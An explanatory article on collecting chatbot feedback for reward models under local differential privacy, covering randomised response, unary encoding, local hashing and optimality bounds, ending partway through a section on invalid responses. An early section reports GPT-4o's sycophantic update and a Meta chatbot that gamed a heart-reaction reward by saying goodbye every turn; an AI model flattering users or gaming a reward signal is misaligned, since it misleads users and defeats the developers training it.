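# Estimating User Preferences for Reward Models under Local Differential Privacy

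## What feedback would be hidden, and what does local differential privacy promise?

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a way of collecting statistics from many people without collecting anyone's true answer. Each person's device randomises the answer using public probabilities before sending it, and the organisation that receives the answers corrects the totals for the randomness. Google and Apple have used the method to count things like browser settings and popular emojis. A chatbot developer could use it to estimate how many users liked a certain kind of response while learning little about what any one user liked.

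Developers want those totals because user judgements can serve as training data. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. The scoring system often includes a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict which responses people will approve of. Errors in the judgements, or in how the developer collects them, can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour.

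### How a judgement becomes a reward

A user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down labels a single response. A developer can learn from these labels by training a classifier to predict the probability of a thumbs up from the conversation and the response.

Other judgements are comparisons: the user sees responses A and B and picks one. A comparison gives neither response a score of its own, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

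P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses. If the scores are equal, half of users should prefer A. If A is ahead by 1, the formula gives 73.1%, and if A is ahead by 2, it gives 88.1%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change these percentages. The formula can also be solved for the gap. If 60% of users prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

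*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains its character chatbots, gives the training rule that follows from this. The reward model's penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, is based on the same formula.

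Preference data is a plausible candidate for LDP because the gap between two responses' scores depends on the share of users who prefer one to the other. The developer can estimate that share without knowing which response any particular user chose.

### What developers have learned from thumbs and hearts

User feedback has faults unrelated to privacy. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw within days because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery down. It did not blame the thumbs data alone, since the update also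 changed how the model used memory and fresher data. But OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, judging it partly by their thumbs and side-by-side choices, with good results. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on Love reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained the model as a classifier to predict the heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which live users gave hearts.

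They then used the score as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users gave 9.7% more hearts when hearts had a small weight and 28% more when the weight was tripled. But at the higher weight, the helpfulness score dropped by 16% and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

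Nie and colleagues found further biases in reward models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and rate only the final answer, so the reward model learns to score wordy answers above clarifying questions. Thumbs up also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The ratio of ups to downs varies so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model can predict ratings fairly well from the topic alone. Reward models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. The team judged such models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score when picking responses for a training set.

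LDP fixes none of this, because an accurate private estimate of a skewed signal is still skewed. Randomisation may make the skew harder to find. Han and colleagues could explain the goodbyes because they could go back and read the training conversations. A developer who holds only randomised reports has no conversations to read, and can check for a pattern only if the reports cover it.

### Why a judgement can be sensitive

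A thumbs up can reveal a good deal about a user when it is linked to the response it rates, though it reveals very little alone. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations. Their choices can expose their strategies, appetite for risk and financial goals. Preferring one answer over another about a divorce, a diagnosis or an election can also reveal private information about a user.

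Feedback of this kind is probably common. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier. In Meta's data, Love reactions clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what the researchers call AI bonding. Even the choice of topic can be revealing. The University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) describes research that found casual, harmless-looking prompts disclose more about people's intentions, travel, opinions and circumstances than they realise.

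People may also read the raw data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. A user may trust a company's published statistics and still not want its staff, its contractors or anyone who breaks into its servers to see an individual judgement. LDP addresses that worry because the true answer never leaves the device.

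### The definition, and one question at ε = 1

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis*, give the standard definition. Let M be the randomising procedure on the device. M satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two true answers v and v′ and any report y that the device could send,

P(M(v) = y) ≤ e^ε · P(M(v′) = y)

Any given report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under any other, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, a report is equally likely under every true answer, so it is pure noise. As ε grows, reports carry more information and provide less privacy.

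The oldest way to meet the definition is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed for surveys on embarrassing subjects. *Local Differential Privacy* (Bebensee, 2019) describes a version with coins. The respondent tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second toss decides between "yes" and "no". Respondents give their true answer 75% of the time, and anyone who says "yes" can plausibly attribute it to the coin. The odds of a true answer are 3 to 1, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

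For a yes/no question at any other ε, the device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. Suppose ε = 1 and the question is "Did you prefer response A?" The device sends "yes" with probability 0.731 if the user preferred A and 0.269 if the user did not. The first probability is e¹ ≈ 2.718 times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

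Suppose 1,000 users answer the question, and 600 of them really preferred A. On average, 439 of those 600 will send "yes", as will 108 of the other 400, for a total of about 546. The developer knows the probabilities and can correct for the distortion: (0.546 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.60. The estimate from any single survey will be off by some amount, because the number of users who lie varies by chance. Without the correction, the developer would estimate support for A at 54.6% and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two responses at 0.19 instead of 0.41.

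What does an individual user get out of this? Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that the user did or did not prefer A. On seeing "yes", the observer should raise that probability to 73.1% and no further. An observer who began at 1% should end at about 2.7%. The protection weakens quickly as ε rises:

| ε | Largest ratio between probabilities (e^ε) | Chance that a yes/no report is true |
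|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The guarantee covers whatever counts as one answer. If a user's judgement is reported twice, with each report separately randomised at ε = 1, the privacy budgets add up to ε = 2. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a stricter version that treats everything a user has ever ranked as one answer, so a single ε limits what the reports reveal about the user's whole set of preferences.

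### What changes when someone trusted holds the data

The original form of differential privacy is now called central differential privacy. Users give their true answers to a trusted party, which adds noise to the statistics or model it releases. The definition compares two whole datasets that differ in one person's record, and requires that no released result be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. Outsiders who see the result learn little about any one person, but the trusted party still sees everyone's true answers.

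Some research on private reward models uses this central approach. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy while training the reward model and then derive the chatbot from that model. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* guards against an adversary who tries to work out prompts, responses or labels from the finished model's outputs. Both methods help protect against outsiders, but an employee could still open the original file.

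Results are less accurate without the trusted party. Bebensee illustrates this with a count of people who have HIV. A central database needs noise of around 1/ε, however many people are in it. In the local model every person adds noise, and the error grows at least in proportion to √n/ε, where n is the number of people. With a million users and ε = 1, the error is about one person in the central model and on the order of a thousand in the local model. An error of a thousand would hide the effect in Meta's experiment, where the 9.7% increase in Love reactions was a rise from about 1,000 to about 1,097 hearts per million prompts.

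### Hiding the label, or the item as well

A judgement consists of a label and an item. The label is what the user thought, such as thumbs up, thumbs down or "prefers response A", and the item is what the user was judging. How much noise the developer must tolerate depends heavily on whether the item is secret too.

Under label differential privacy, only the label is secret. The developer knows which response or pair of responses the user judged, but receives a randomised verdict. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) sets up the local version for comparisons, in which the device sends the true preference with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the reverse otherwise, as in the yes/no example. The developer can therefore sort the reports by item without error, and the noise in one item's result comes only from the people who judged that item.

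If the item is also secret, the protected answer is the whole label-item pair. A report must be nearly as likely to come from a user who disliked a response about tax as from one who liked a response about chemotherapy. The developer can no longer sort the reports by item, because any report might have come from a user with any pair. Every user therefore adds noise to the count of every pair, including pairs that almost nobody has.

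Which of these makes sense depends on what the developer already knows. When a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, those servers produced the response, so hiding the item in the feedback report achieves little if the developer also logs the conversation under the same user's name. Hiding the item is worthwhile when the model runs on the user's own device, or when the developer does not keep conversations or cannot link them to reports. Label privacy can leak as well. A user whose device randomises a thumbs down may then type "that's wrong". The server can also see, without any report, whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, which is one of the signals that Nie and colleagues tried.

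### A finite list, and an example to carry forward

The counting methods in this field need a list of possible answers that is fixed in advance and known to both the device and the developer. This is easy for emojis, and Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes counting them over a dictionary of 2,600. Such a list becomes impractical when the answer can be any string of text, because even ten-letter strings of upper- and lower-case letters have 52¹⁰ possibilities, or about 140 million billion. A chatbot's responses are far longer than ten letters, and many of them appear only once.

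Free-form responses must therefore be sorted into categories before anyone can count them, and if the item is secret, the device has to do the sorting. Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes a system that suggests how. Apple generates artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to the devices of users who have opted in. Each device compares these with a few of the user's real emails and picks the closest match, and Apple learns only which artificial emails were picked most often overall. A developer could send out 500 typical responses in the same way and have each device report the nearest one. The developer would then learn how users feel about a category but couldn't tell good responses from bad ones within it.

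From here on, the example is a developer with 1,000,000 users, each of whom sends one report. There are 2 labels (thumbs up and thumbs down) and 500 items (response categories), which makes 1,000 label-item pairs. Both the label and the item are secret, and the privacy budget is ε = 1. On average, 1,000 users hold each pair. A common pair, such as a thumbs up for help with an email, has 20,000 holders, or 2% of users. A rare pair, such as a thumbs down for advice about a particular medicine, has 200, or 0.02%. Because each user reports only once, the example does not yet involve budgets adding up over time.

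### Where companies already use LDP

Google built one of the first large systems, RAPPOR, to learn which homepages and settings were common among users of its Chrome browser. Each user's device wrote the answer as a row of bits and flipped some at random, a method closely related to the unary encoding discussed later. RAPPOR is now deprecated, according to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* by the privacy blogger Ted. Google has since collected new words from its Gboard keyboard at a local ε of 10 per word. Microsoft collects data on how long Windows users spend in particular apps, with ε = 1.672 for each six-hour period.

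Apple's use is the most varied. Ted lists daily budgets per user from ε = 2 for the types of health data people record to ε = 16 for new words. Apple counts emojis at ε = 4. At that setting, a user answering a yes/no question would give the true answer 98% of the time. The running example, at ε = 1, is therefore stricter than most of what companies have deployed, and its results will be noisier.

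Apple's work on Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emojis from a written description, is the closest any of this comes to training a chatbot. Apple polls devices on whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and the devices send back noisy answers. A phrase becomes visible only once hundreds of people have used it. Apple uses the results to test its models on popular requests, but these counts don't include users' ratings of the emojis they got.

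No developer is publicly known to train a reward model on feedback collected under LDP. This is only weak evidence that none does, since companies don't have to announce it. Ted calls the list of deployments "almost certainly incomplete". A newer public registry, described in Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, depends on companies and agencies to report their own projects.

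## How can true counts be recovered from randomised answers?

In the yes/no survey, the developer recovered the true count by subtracting the number of "yes" reports expected if nobody had preferred A, then rescaling. This correction, called calibration, works for a list of any length. A longer list can make the result much noisier, by an amount that depends on how the device writes down the answer before randomising it.

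*Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) describes most methods in this field as three steps. The device first encodes the user's answer, for example as a number or a row of bits. It then randomly perturbs the encoded answer and sends the result to the developer's server. Finally, the server aggregates all the reports into an estimated count for each answer on the list.

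To aggregate the reports, the server needs a rule for which answers each report counts towards. Wang and colleagues say that a report "supports" those answers. A "yes" supports only one answer, but a row of bits can support several. Two probabilities then describe a method:

- p is the probability that a user's report supports the user's true answer.
- q is the probability that the report supports any one particular answer that the user does not hold.

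Paterson and Stinson (2026), in *An introduction to local differential privacy protocols using block designs*, suggest thinking of p as a true positive rate and q as a false positive rate. In the yes/no survey, p was 0.731 and q was 0.269. The scheme requires p to be the same for every true answer, and q to be the same for every pairing of a true answer with a different answer.

### Calibration, and why it is right on average

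Suppose n users send reports and a fraction f of them hold a certain answer. Let C be the number of reports that support it. The nf holders each produce a supporting report with probability p, and the n(1 − f) other users each produce one with probability q. The expected value of C is therefore

E[C] = nf·p + n(1 − f)·q = nq + nf(p − q)

The developer wants nf, the true number of holders. Solving for it gives the estimate:

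estimate = (C − nq) / (p − q)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because replacing C with its expected value makes the numerator nf(p − q) and the estimate nf, which is the true count. The developer expects nq supporting reports if nobody holds the answer and np if everybody does, and calibration rescales this range to run from 0 to n.

The proof doesn't depend on which other answers people hold, but it assumes that everyone holds exactly one answer on the list. Invalid responses, which the next section covers, break that assumption.

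Paterson and Stinson give a small example in which reports and answers don't match one to one. There are four possible answers and six possible reports, and each report stands for a different pair of answers. Three of the six reports include the user's true answer. The device sends each of those three with probability 1/4 and each of the other three with probability 1/12. The first probability is three times the second, so ε = ln 3. In this example, p is 3/4 and q is 5/12.

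Suppose that 18 users send reports, and 10 of the reports support answer 1. If nobody held answer 1, the developer would expect 18 × 5/12 = 7.5 such reports. The estimate is therefore (10 − 7.5) / (3/4 − 5/12) = 7.5 users, or 5/12 of the total. Calibrated estimates can be fractional or negative. If only 7 reports had supported answer 1, the estimate would have been −1.5 users.

### How far off a single estimate is likely to be

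A method can be right on average and still be badly wrong in a single survey. The usual measure of this error is the variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth.

Each report either supports the answer or doesn't, so it works like a coin toss. The variance of such a toss is p(1 − p) for a holder and q(1 − q) for anyone else. Devices randomise independently of one another, so the variances add up:

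Var[C] = nf·p(1 − p) + n(1 − f)·q(1 − q)

Calibration divides C by (p − q), which divides the variance by (p − q)². We can tidy the result using the identity p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q):

Var[estimate] = nq(1 − q)/(p − q)² + nf(1 − p − q)/(p − q)

The first term of the variance is present even if no user holds the answer, because some users' reports support it by chance. For a rare answer, this term is nearly the whole variance. The second term grows with the number of users who hold the answer.

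The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With many reports, the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution, so it falls within one standard deviation of the truth about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95% of the time. In the yes/no survey, p + q = 1, so the second term of the variance disappears. The first term is 1,000 × 0.92 = 920, which gives a standard deviation of about 30 users. If 600 of the 1,000 users preferred A, the developer would usually get an estimate between 570 and 630.

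This formula measures only the noise that the devices add. If a developer treats the users as a sample in order to draw conclusions about future users too, sampling error adds nf(1 − f) to the variance. Paterson and Stinson's version of the formula includes this term. In the running example, sampling error adds less than 20,000 to the variance of any count, while randomisation adds millions.

### Generalised randomised response on a long list

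The most direct way to handle more than two answers is generalised randomised response (GRR), which Wang and colleagues call direct encoding. The device sends either the true answer or a different one from the list, chosen at random. With d answers on the list,

p = e^ε / (e^ε + d − 1) and q = 1 / (e^ε + d − 1)

The ratio p/q is exactly e^ε, so GRR satisfies the definition of LDP. But because d is in the denominator, the device rarely sends the true pair when there are many possible pairs. In the running example, with 1,000 label-item pairs and ε = 1, it sends the true pair only 0.27% of the time and each wrong pair 0.10% of the time.

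On average, about 1,033 reports will name the common pair, which 20,000 of the million users hold, and about 998 will name a pair that nobody holds. Those 20,000 users therefore raise the count by only about 34 reports, while chance alone typically moves it by about 32. Calibration turns reports back into users by multiplying everything by 583, including the chance variation. The resulting standard deviation is about 18,400 users for a rare pair and slightly more for the common one, nearly as large as the 20,000 the developer is trying to measure.

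For a rare answer, the general formula is

variance ≈ n(d − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)²

This is about 339 per user in the running example. Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles it.

### Giving every answer its own bit

Unary encoding avoids this problem by writing the user's answer as a row of bits, one for each answer on the list. In the running example, the row has a 1 in the position of the user's pair and 0s in the other 999 positions. The device then randomises each bit separately. The 1 stays a 1 with probability p, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability q. A report supports every answer whose bit is 1, so p and q mean the same as before and the calibration formula still applies.

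Sending 1,000 randomised bits does not reveal far more than sending a single answer. Suppose two users have different pairs, v and v′. Before randomisation, their rows differ only in positions v and v′. The device randomises each bit independently, so the probability of any report is a product of 1,000 factors, one for each bit. The two users share 998 of those factors, which cancel when we divide one user's probability of sending a given report by the other's.

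Only positions v and v′ are left. The report that best distinguishes the two users has a 1 at v and a 0 at v′. Its two remaining factors are p(1 − q) for the user who holds v and q(1 − p) for the user who holds v′. The largest possible ratio is therefore

e^ε = p(1 − q) / [(1 − p)q], or ε = ln[p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)]

This formula does not include the length of the list, so the device doesn't need to add more noise to each bit when the list is longer.

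Google's RAPPOR, in its basic form, used the symmetric version, in which zeros and ones are equally likely to survive. That means p + q = 1, and the formula for ε then gives

p = e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) + 1)

In one of RAPPOR's settings, the device flipped each bit with probability 1/4, giving ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. (RAPPOR also randomised a second time for users who report repeatedly.) At ε = 1, each bit stays unchanged with probability 0.622, and the variance is 3.92 per user regardless of the number of possible answers. In the running example, the standard deviation is about 1,979 users, roughly a ninth of GRR's.

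### Why the best setting keeps the 1 only half the time

The privacy formula doesn't require zeros and ones to be treated alike. Many combinations of p and q give the same ε, and Wang and colleagues looked for the one with the smallest variance when the answer is rare.

The calculation is easiest with odds. Let t = q/(1 − q) be the odds that a 0 turns into a 1. The privacy formula then fixes the odds that the 1 survives: p/(1 − p) = e^ε·t. Substituting these into the first term of the variance gives

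variance ≈ n(e^(2ε)·t + 2e^ε + 1/t) / (e^ε − 1)²

If t is large, the first part inside the brackets is large, because too many zeros turn into ones. If t is small, 1/t is large, because the real 1 rarely survives. The sum is smallest when e^(2ε)·t equals 1/t, which happens at t = e^(−ε). This gives

q = 1 / (e^ε + 1) and p = 1/2

With these values, the variance for a rare answer is 4ne^ε / (e^ε − 1)². The method is optimised unary encoding (OUE).

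The best method replaces the bit that marks the user's answer with a fair coin toss. Wang and colleagues explain this by treating ε as a budget that the device divides between the 1 and the zeros. Each row has a single 1 and, in the running example, 999 zeros, so almost all of the noise in the count for any given answer comes from people who don't hold it and whose zeros have turned into ones. The device therefore does best to use the whole budget to protect the zeros from noise, which leaves nothing for the 1 and makes it a coin toss. The developer can still count the people who hold an answer because 50% of them report a 1 in that position, compared with 26.9% of everyone else.

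The developer should expect about 273,600 reports with a 1 in the common pair's position, and about 268,900 for a pair that nobody holds. The difference is about 4,600 reports, while chance typically moves the count by only about 440. After calibration, the standard deviation is about 1,920 users, so the developer's estimate for the common pair will be between 16,200 and 23,800 about 95% of the time. Under GRR, that range would be roughly −16,700 to 56,700.

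At ε = 1, OUE's variance is only 6% lower than the symmetric version's, but the gap grows with ε. At ε = 4, the symmetric version has more than twice OUE's variance. OUE's advantage also depends on the answer being rare, because the second term of the variance is exactly nf with OUE's probabilities and zero in the symmetric version. At ε = 1, the symmetric version is therefore more accurate for any answer that more than about 23.5% of users hold, though no pair in the running example is nearly that common.

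### Shorter messages with local hashing

A phone can easily send a row of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes, but a row of a million bits is less convenient. The full version of RAPPOR shortened its rows by hashing, which assigns each answer to a few positions using a fixed but scrambled rule. Two answers could then share some positions and not others, so q was no longer the same for all answers and simple calibration stopped working. Google reduced the problem by dividing users into groups with different hashing rules, and used regression to estimate the counts.

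In local hashing, each device randomly picks its own rule for sorting all the possible answers into g buckets. It applies GRR to the bucket containing the user's true answer, then sends the resulting bucket and the rule. The report counts as support for every answer in the bucket sent. The user's true answer gets support with probability e^ε/(e^ε + g − 1), and any other answer gets it with probability 1/g.

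With two buckets, the report contains little information even if the device sends the right bucket. With many buckets, the device is less likely to send the right one, as happens when GRR is used on a long list. Wang and colleagues found that the best number is g = e^ε + 1. At that value the two probabilities become 1/2 and 1/(e^ε + 1), the same as in OUE, so optimised local hashing is in effect OUE with a shorter message. The number of buckets has to be whole, so at ε = 1 the developer would use 4 instead of 3.72, which raises the variance from 3.68 to 3.69 per user.

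Shortening the messages makes more work for the server. Cormode, Maddock and Maple (2020), in *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy [Experiments, Analysis and Benchmarks]*, note that the server must apply every user's rule to every answer on the list, which means a billion calculations in the running example. They propose a faster variant in which all devices choose from a small shared set of rules. This weakens the theoretical guarantee, but in their experiments the variant's accuracy approached that of the original.

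### Which method to use

For rare answers, the choice between GRR and OUE comes down to comparing two variances with the same denominator. GRR has d − 2 + e^ε on top and OUE has 4e^ε. GRR is therefore better when

d < 3e^ε + 2

GRR is the better choice for lists of up to 10 answers at ε = 1, up to 24 at ε = 2, and up to 165 at ε = 4. For longer lists, Wang and colleagues recommend OUE if the devices can send one bit for each possible answer, and local hashing if they can't. In the running example, GRR would be the better choice only if ε were about 5.8 or more.

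The rule slightly favours GRR because it omits the second term of the variance, which matters on a short list, where some answers must be common. With 10 answers and ε = 1, including that term makes GRR's total variance about 8% higher than OUE's.

The following table compares the methods for a rare pair in the running example, with 1,000 pairs, a million users and ε = 1.

| Method | p | q | Variance per user | Standard deviation (users) | Message |
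|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRR | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 339 | 18,400 | 10 bits |
| Symmetric unary encoding | 0.622 | 0.378 | 3.92 | 1,979 | 1,000 bits |
| OUE | 0.500 | 0.269 | 3.68 | 1,919 | 1,000 bits |
| Local hashing, 4 buckets | 0.475 | 0.250 | 3.69 | 1,921 | hashing rule + 2 bits |

GRR would need about 92 times as many users to match OUE's accuracy. Another option is to add Laplace noise, a standard tool of central differential privacy, to every number in the row and then sum the rows. This gives a variance of 8 per user, more than twice OUE's.

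A yes/no question at the same ε has a variance of 0.92 per user, exactly a quarter of OUE's. Going from two answers to a long list therefore doubles the standard deviation, but with OUE, making the list even longer adds no further error to any one count. However, fewer users hold each answer as the list grows, and the standard deviation of 1,919 is already almost ten times the 200 users who hold a rare pair. A later section addresses this problem.

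These comparisons rank methods by error at a fixed ε, but methods with the same ε can give users different levels of protection, because ε limits only the worst case. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measures protection in other ways, including how often an attacker who sees one report can guess the user's true answer. If all 1,000 pairs are equally likely, a blind guess is right 0.10% of the time. At ε = 1, the attacker's success rate by the paper's formulas is 0.27% with GRR, 0.19% with OUE and 0.16% with symmetric unary encoding.

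Nam, Park and Lee (2026) prove in *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in LDP* that no ε-LDP method gives the guesser better odds than GRR in this guessing game. So on a long list, GRR gives the developer the least accurate counts of these methods and also gives an attacker the best chance of identifying one user's answer. The choice between the two kinds of unary encoding is less clear-cut, because the symmetric version is somewhat less accurate but leaks slightly less to this attacker.

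### Could a cleverer encoding do much better?

Wang and colleagues left open whether OUE and local hashing were the best possible. Pan (2026), in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, answers this with an exact lower bound. The bound applies to the total squared error: take the difference between the estimated and true share of users for each answer, square it, and add up the squares over the whole list. For lists of at least e^ε + 1 answers, the smallest achievable value in the worst case is

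(d − 1)[4de^ε − (e^ε + 1)²] / [nd(e^ε − 1)²]

In the running example this comes to 0.003674, and OUE's total is about 0.25% higher, at 0.003684. A perfect encoding would reduce the typical error per pair from 1,919 users to 1,917. Switching from GRR to OUE removes a lot of noise, but improving the encoding further would remove very little more.

Pan's proof starts from an earlier result that any LDP method can be converted, without losing accuracy, into one where each possible report has only two probabilities, a high one for the answers it supports and a low one for the rest, in the ratio e^ε. Pan then shuffles the answers' names at random so that the method treats all answers alike. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information data contain about an unknown quantity, gives an upper limit on the accuracy of such a method. This limit is highest when every report supports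 the same number of answers, k, and k equals d/(e^ε + 1).

In the running example, k is 269. An OUE report contains about 269 ones on average, but the number varies from one report to the next. In Subset Selection, an older method, the device always sends exactly 269 pairs, and the true pair is among them about half the time. Paterson and Stinson's example with six reports is a small version of this, with k = 2 and four answers. Subset Selection reaches Pan's bound, apart from a tiny loss when k has to be rounded. According to Gonze and colleagues, Google has recently built Subset Selection into its Gboard keyboard.

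Its drawback is the message. Pan shows that k·log₂(ed/k) bits are enough, which is just under 900 in the running example. Two variants are much more compact:

| Method | Error above the bound | Message for 1,000 pairs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset Selection | almost none | up to about 900 bits | long messages |
| Weighted Subset Selection | almost none | about 19 bits | heavy computation in advance |
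| Optimised Count-Mean Sketch | about 0.25% | about 22 bits | slightly less accurate |
| OUE | about 0.25% | 1,000 bits | long messages |

Weighted Subset Selection uses only a small, carefully chosen collection of the possible subsets, and uses some more often than others. The number of steps needed to find the collection grows with d⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for a list of 1,000, so Pan suggests computing collections once for common list sizes and sharing them. Optimised Count-Mean Sketch is a form of local hashing, adapted from a method that Apple developed. Pan puts its error at 0.09% above the bound for 100 answers at ε = 1, before accounting for the rounding of 3.72 buckets to 4. With rounding included, it does about as well as OUE in the running example, and its message is far shorter.

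One of Pan's tests used more than 170,000 clicks from a Hungarian news site, with 26,000 possible answers. The errors of both Subset Selection and Optimised Count-Mean Sketch matched the theoretical minimum. Preparing Weighted Subset Selection for that many answers would have taken too much computation.

The result is less surprising given an exact bound that Chai and Nayak published in 2023, which Paterson and Stinson review. That bound is for the closely related problem of estimating the underlying probabilities from a sample of users. For the running example, it gives the same figure as Pan's version for that problem. Pan's main addition is to cover counts of the actual users, for any number of users.

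Gentle (2025) had also proved, in *Necessity of Block Designs for Optimal Locally Private Distribution Estimation*, that the subsets of answers supported by an optimal method's reports must form a balanced design. In such a design, all answers appear in equally many subsets, and all pairs of answers appear together in equally many subsets. Some balanced designs need only as many possible reports as there are answers, which would mean 10-bit messages for 1,000 pairs, but these exist only for certain list sizes. Gentle's proof assumes that all reports share the same high and low probabilities. Pan's weighted version drops that assumption, so it can have short messages for other sizes too.

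### What the bound leaves open

Pan's proof of the minimum assumes that the estimator is unbiased, although Pan states the result as though it applied to every estimator. A biased estimator can have a smaller error. In an extreme case with only 1,000 users and 1,000 pairs, Pan's formula gives a minimum total squared error of 3.67, but a developer who ignored the reports and guessed 0.1% for every pair would have a total of at most 0.999. That guess is useless, but more sensible biased estimators, such as ones that replace negative counts with zero, can also have errors below Pan's minimum in some cases. They are among the remedies for rare pairs discussed later.

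Nam and colleagues develop a more general theory that allows biased estimators. They show that some form of Subset Selection is optimal for a broad class of problems that treat all answers alike. Their worked examples concern decisions based on one report, so they don't show how much a biased estimator could improve counts of a million users' answers.

The bound also applies to estimating the whole list at once. A developer interested in only one pair could instead ask every device a yes/no question about that pair. At ε = 1, this would cut the standard deviation from 1,919 users to 960, but the developer would learn nothing about the other 999 pairs. Nam and colleagues confirm that no ε-LDP method is more informative than ordinary randomised response for a question with two answers.

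## What happens when an answer is off the list or does not apply?

Calibration gives correct estimates on average only if every user has exactly one answer on the list. Real feedback often violates this assumption, because a user may have judged a response that fits none of the developer's categories or may have nothing to report on the question. The developer must decide what the device should send for such an invalid response, and a poor choice can produce so many false reports that a rare answer is hard to detect.

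### Where invalid responses come from

The simplest cause is an incomplete list. For example, a developer who wrote 500 response categories in the spring may have none that fits a feature launched in the summer.

Pruning can also leave a user's answer off the list. When a list is too long to count in full, the developer can narrow it in rounds. *Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification* (Wang, Li and Jha, 2017) describes a method that represents each answer as a string of bits and splits the users into groups. The first group reports only the first few bits of their answers, and the server keeps the most common beginnings. The next group reports longer beginnings, which the server counts only if they extend one that it kept. By the last round, many users hold an answer that the server has already dropped.

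A third cause is asking about one label at a time. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-class Item Mining under Local Differential Privacy*, describe a simple design that divides users at random into one group per label and asks each group which item they gave that label. A user who gave a thumbs up may land in the group that gets the question about thumbs down. If half of users gave each label, half of all responses are invalid. With ten equally common labels, 90% would be. (A device can also make an item invalid by randomly changing its label, which the next section covers.)

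### Why the device cannot stay silent

Suppose a device gets the question "Which category did you give a thumbs down?" and sends nothing if the user gave a thumbs up. The developer then knows for certain whether the user gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The probability of sending nothing is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of these probabilities. The device therefore has to protect "invalid" like any other true answer.

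W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft web standard for measuring advertising, follows the same principle. When a site requests a report on which advertisements came before a purchase, the browser always returns one, filled with zeros if no advertisement matches. The browser encrypts the report, so the site can't see the zeros. A separate service that the browser trusts then sums many reports and adds noise to the total. LDP has no such service, so the device must randomise an empty answer like any other.

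A user can safely send no answer only if the developer already knows which users have one to give. Under label differential privacy the developer does know, because the server can see which response each user rated.

### Replacing the answer with a random one

A device with an invalid response can still send a report by using random substitution. It picks an item from the list at random, then randomises it as though it were the user's real answer.

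Suppose m of the n users do this and the list has d items. On average, m/d of them pick any particular item, and the server can't distinguish them from users who actually hold it. Each one supports the item with probability p instead of q, the probability for a user who doesn't hold it. The calibrated numerator, C − nq, is therefore too high by m(p − q)/d on average. Dividing by (p − q) gives a bias of m/d users.

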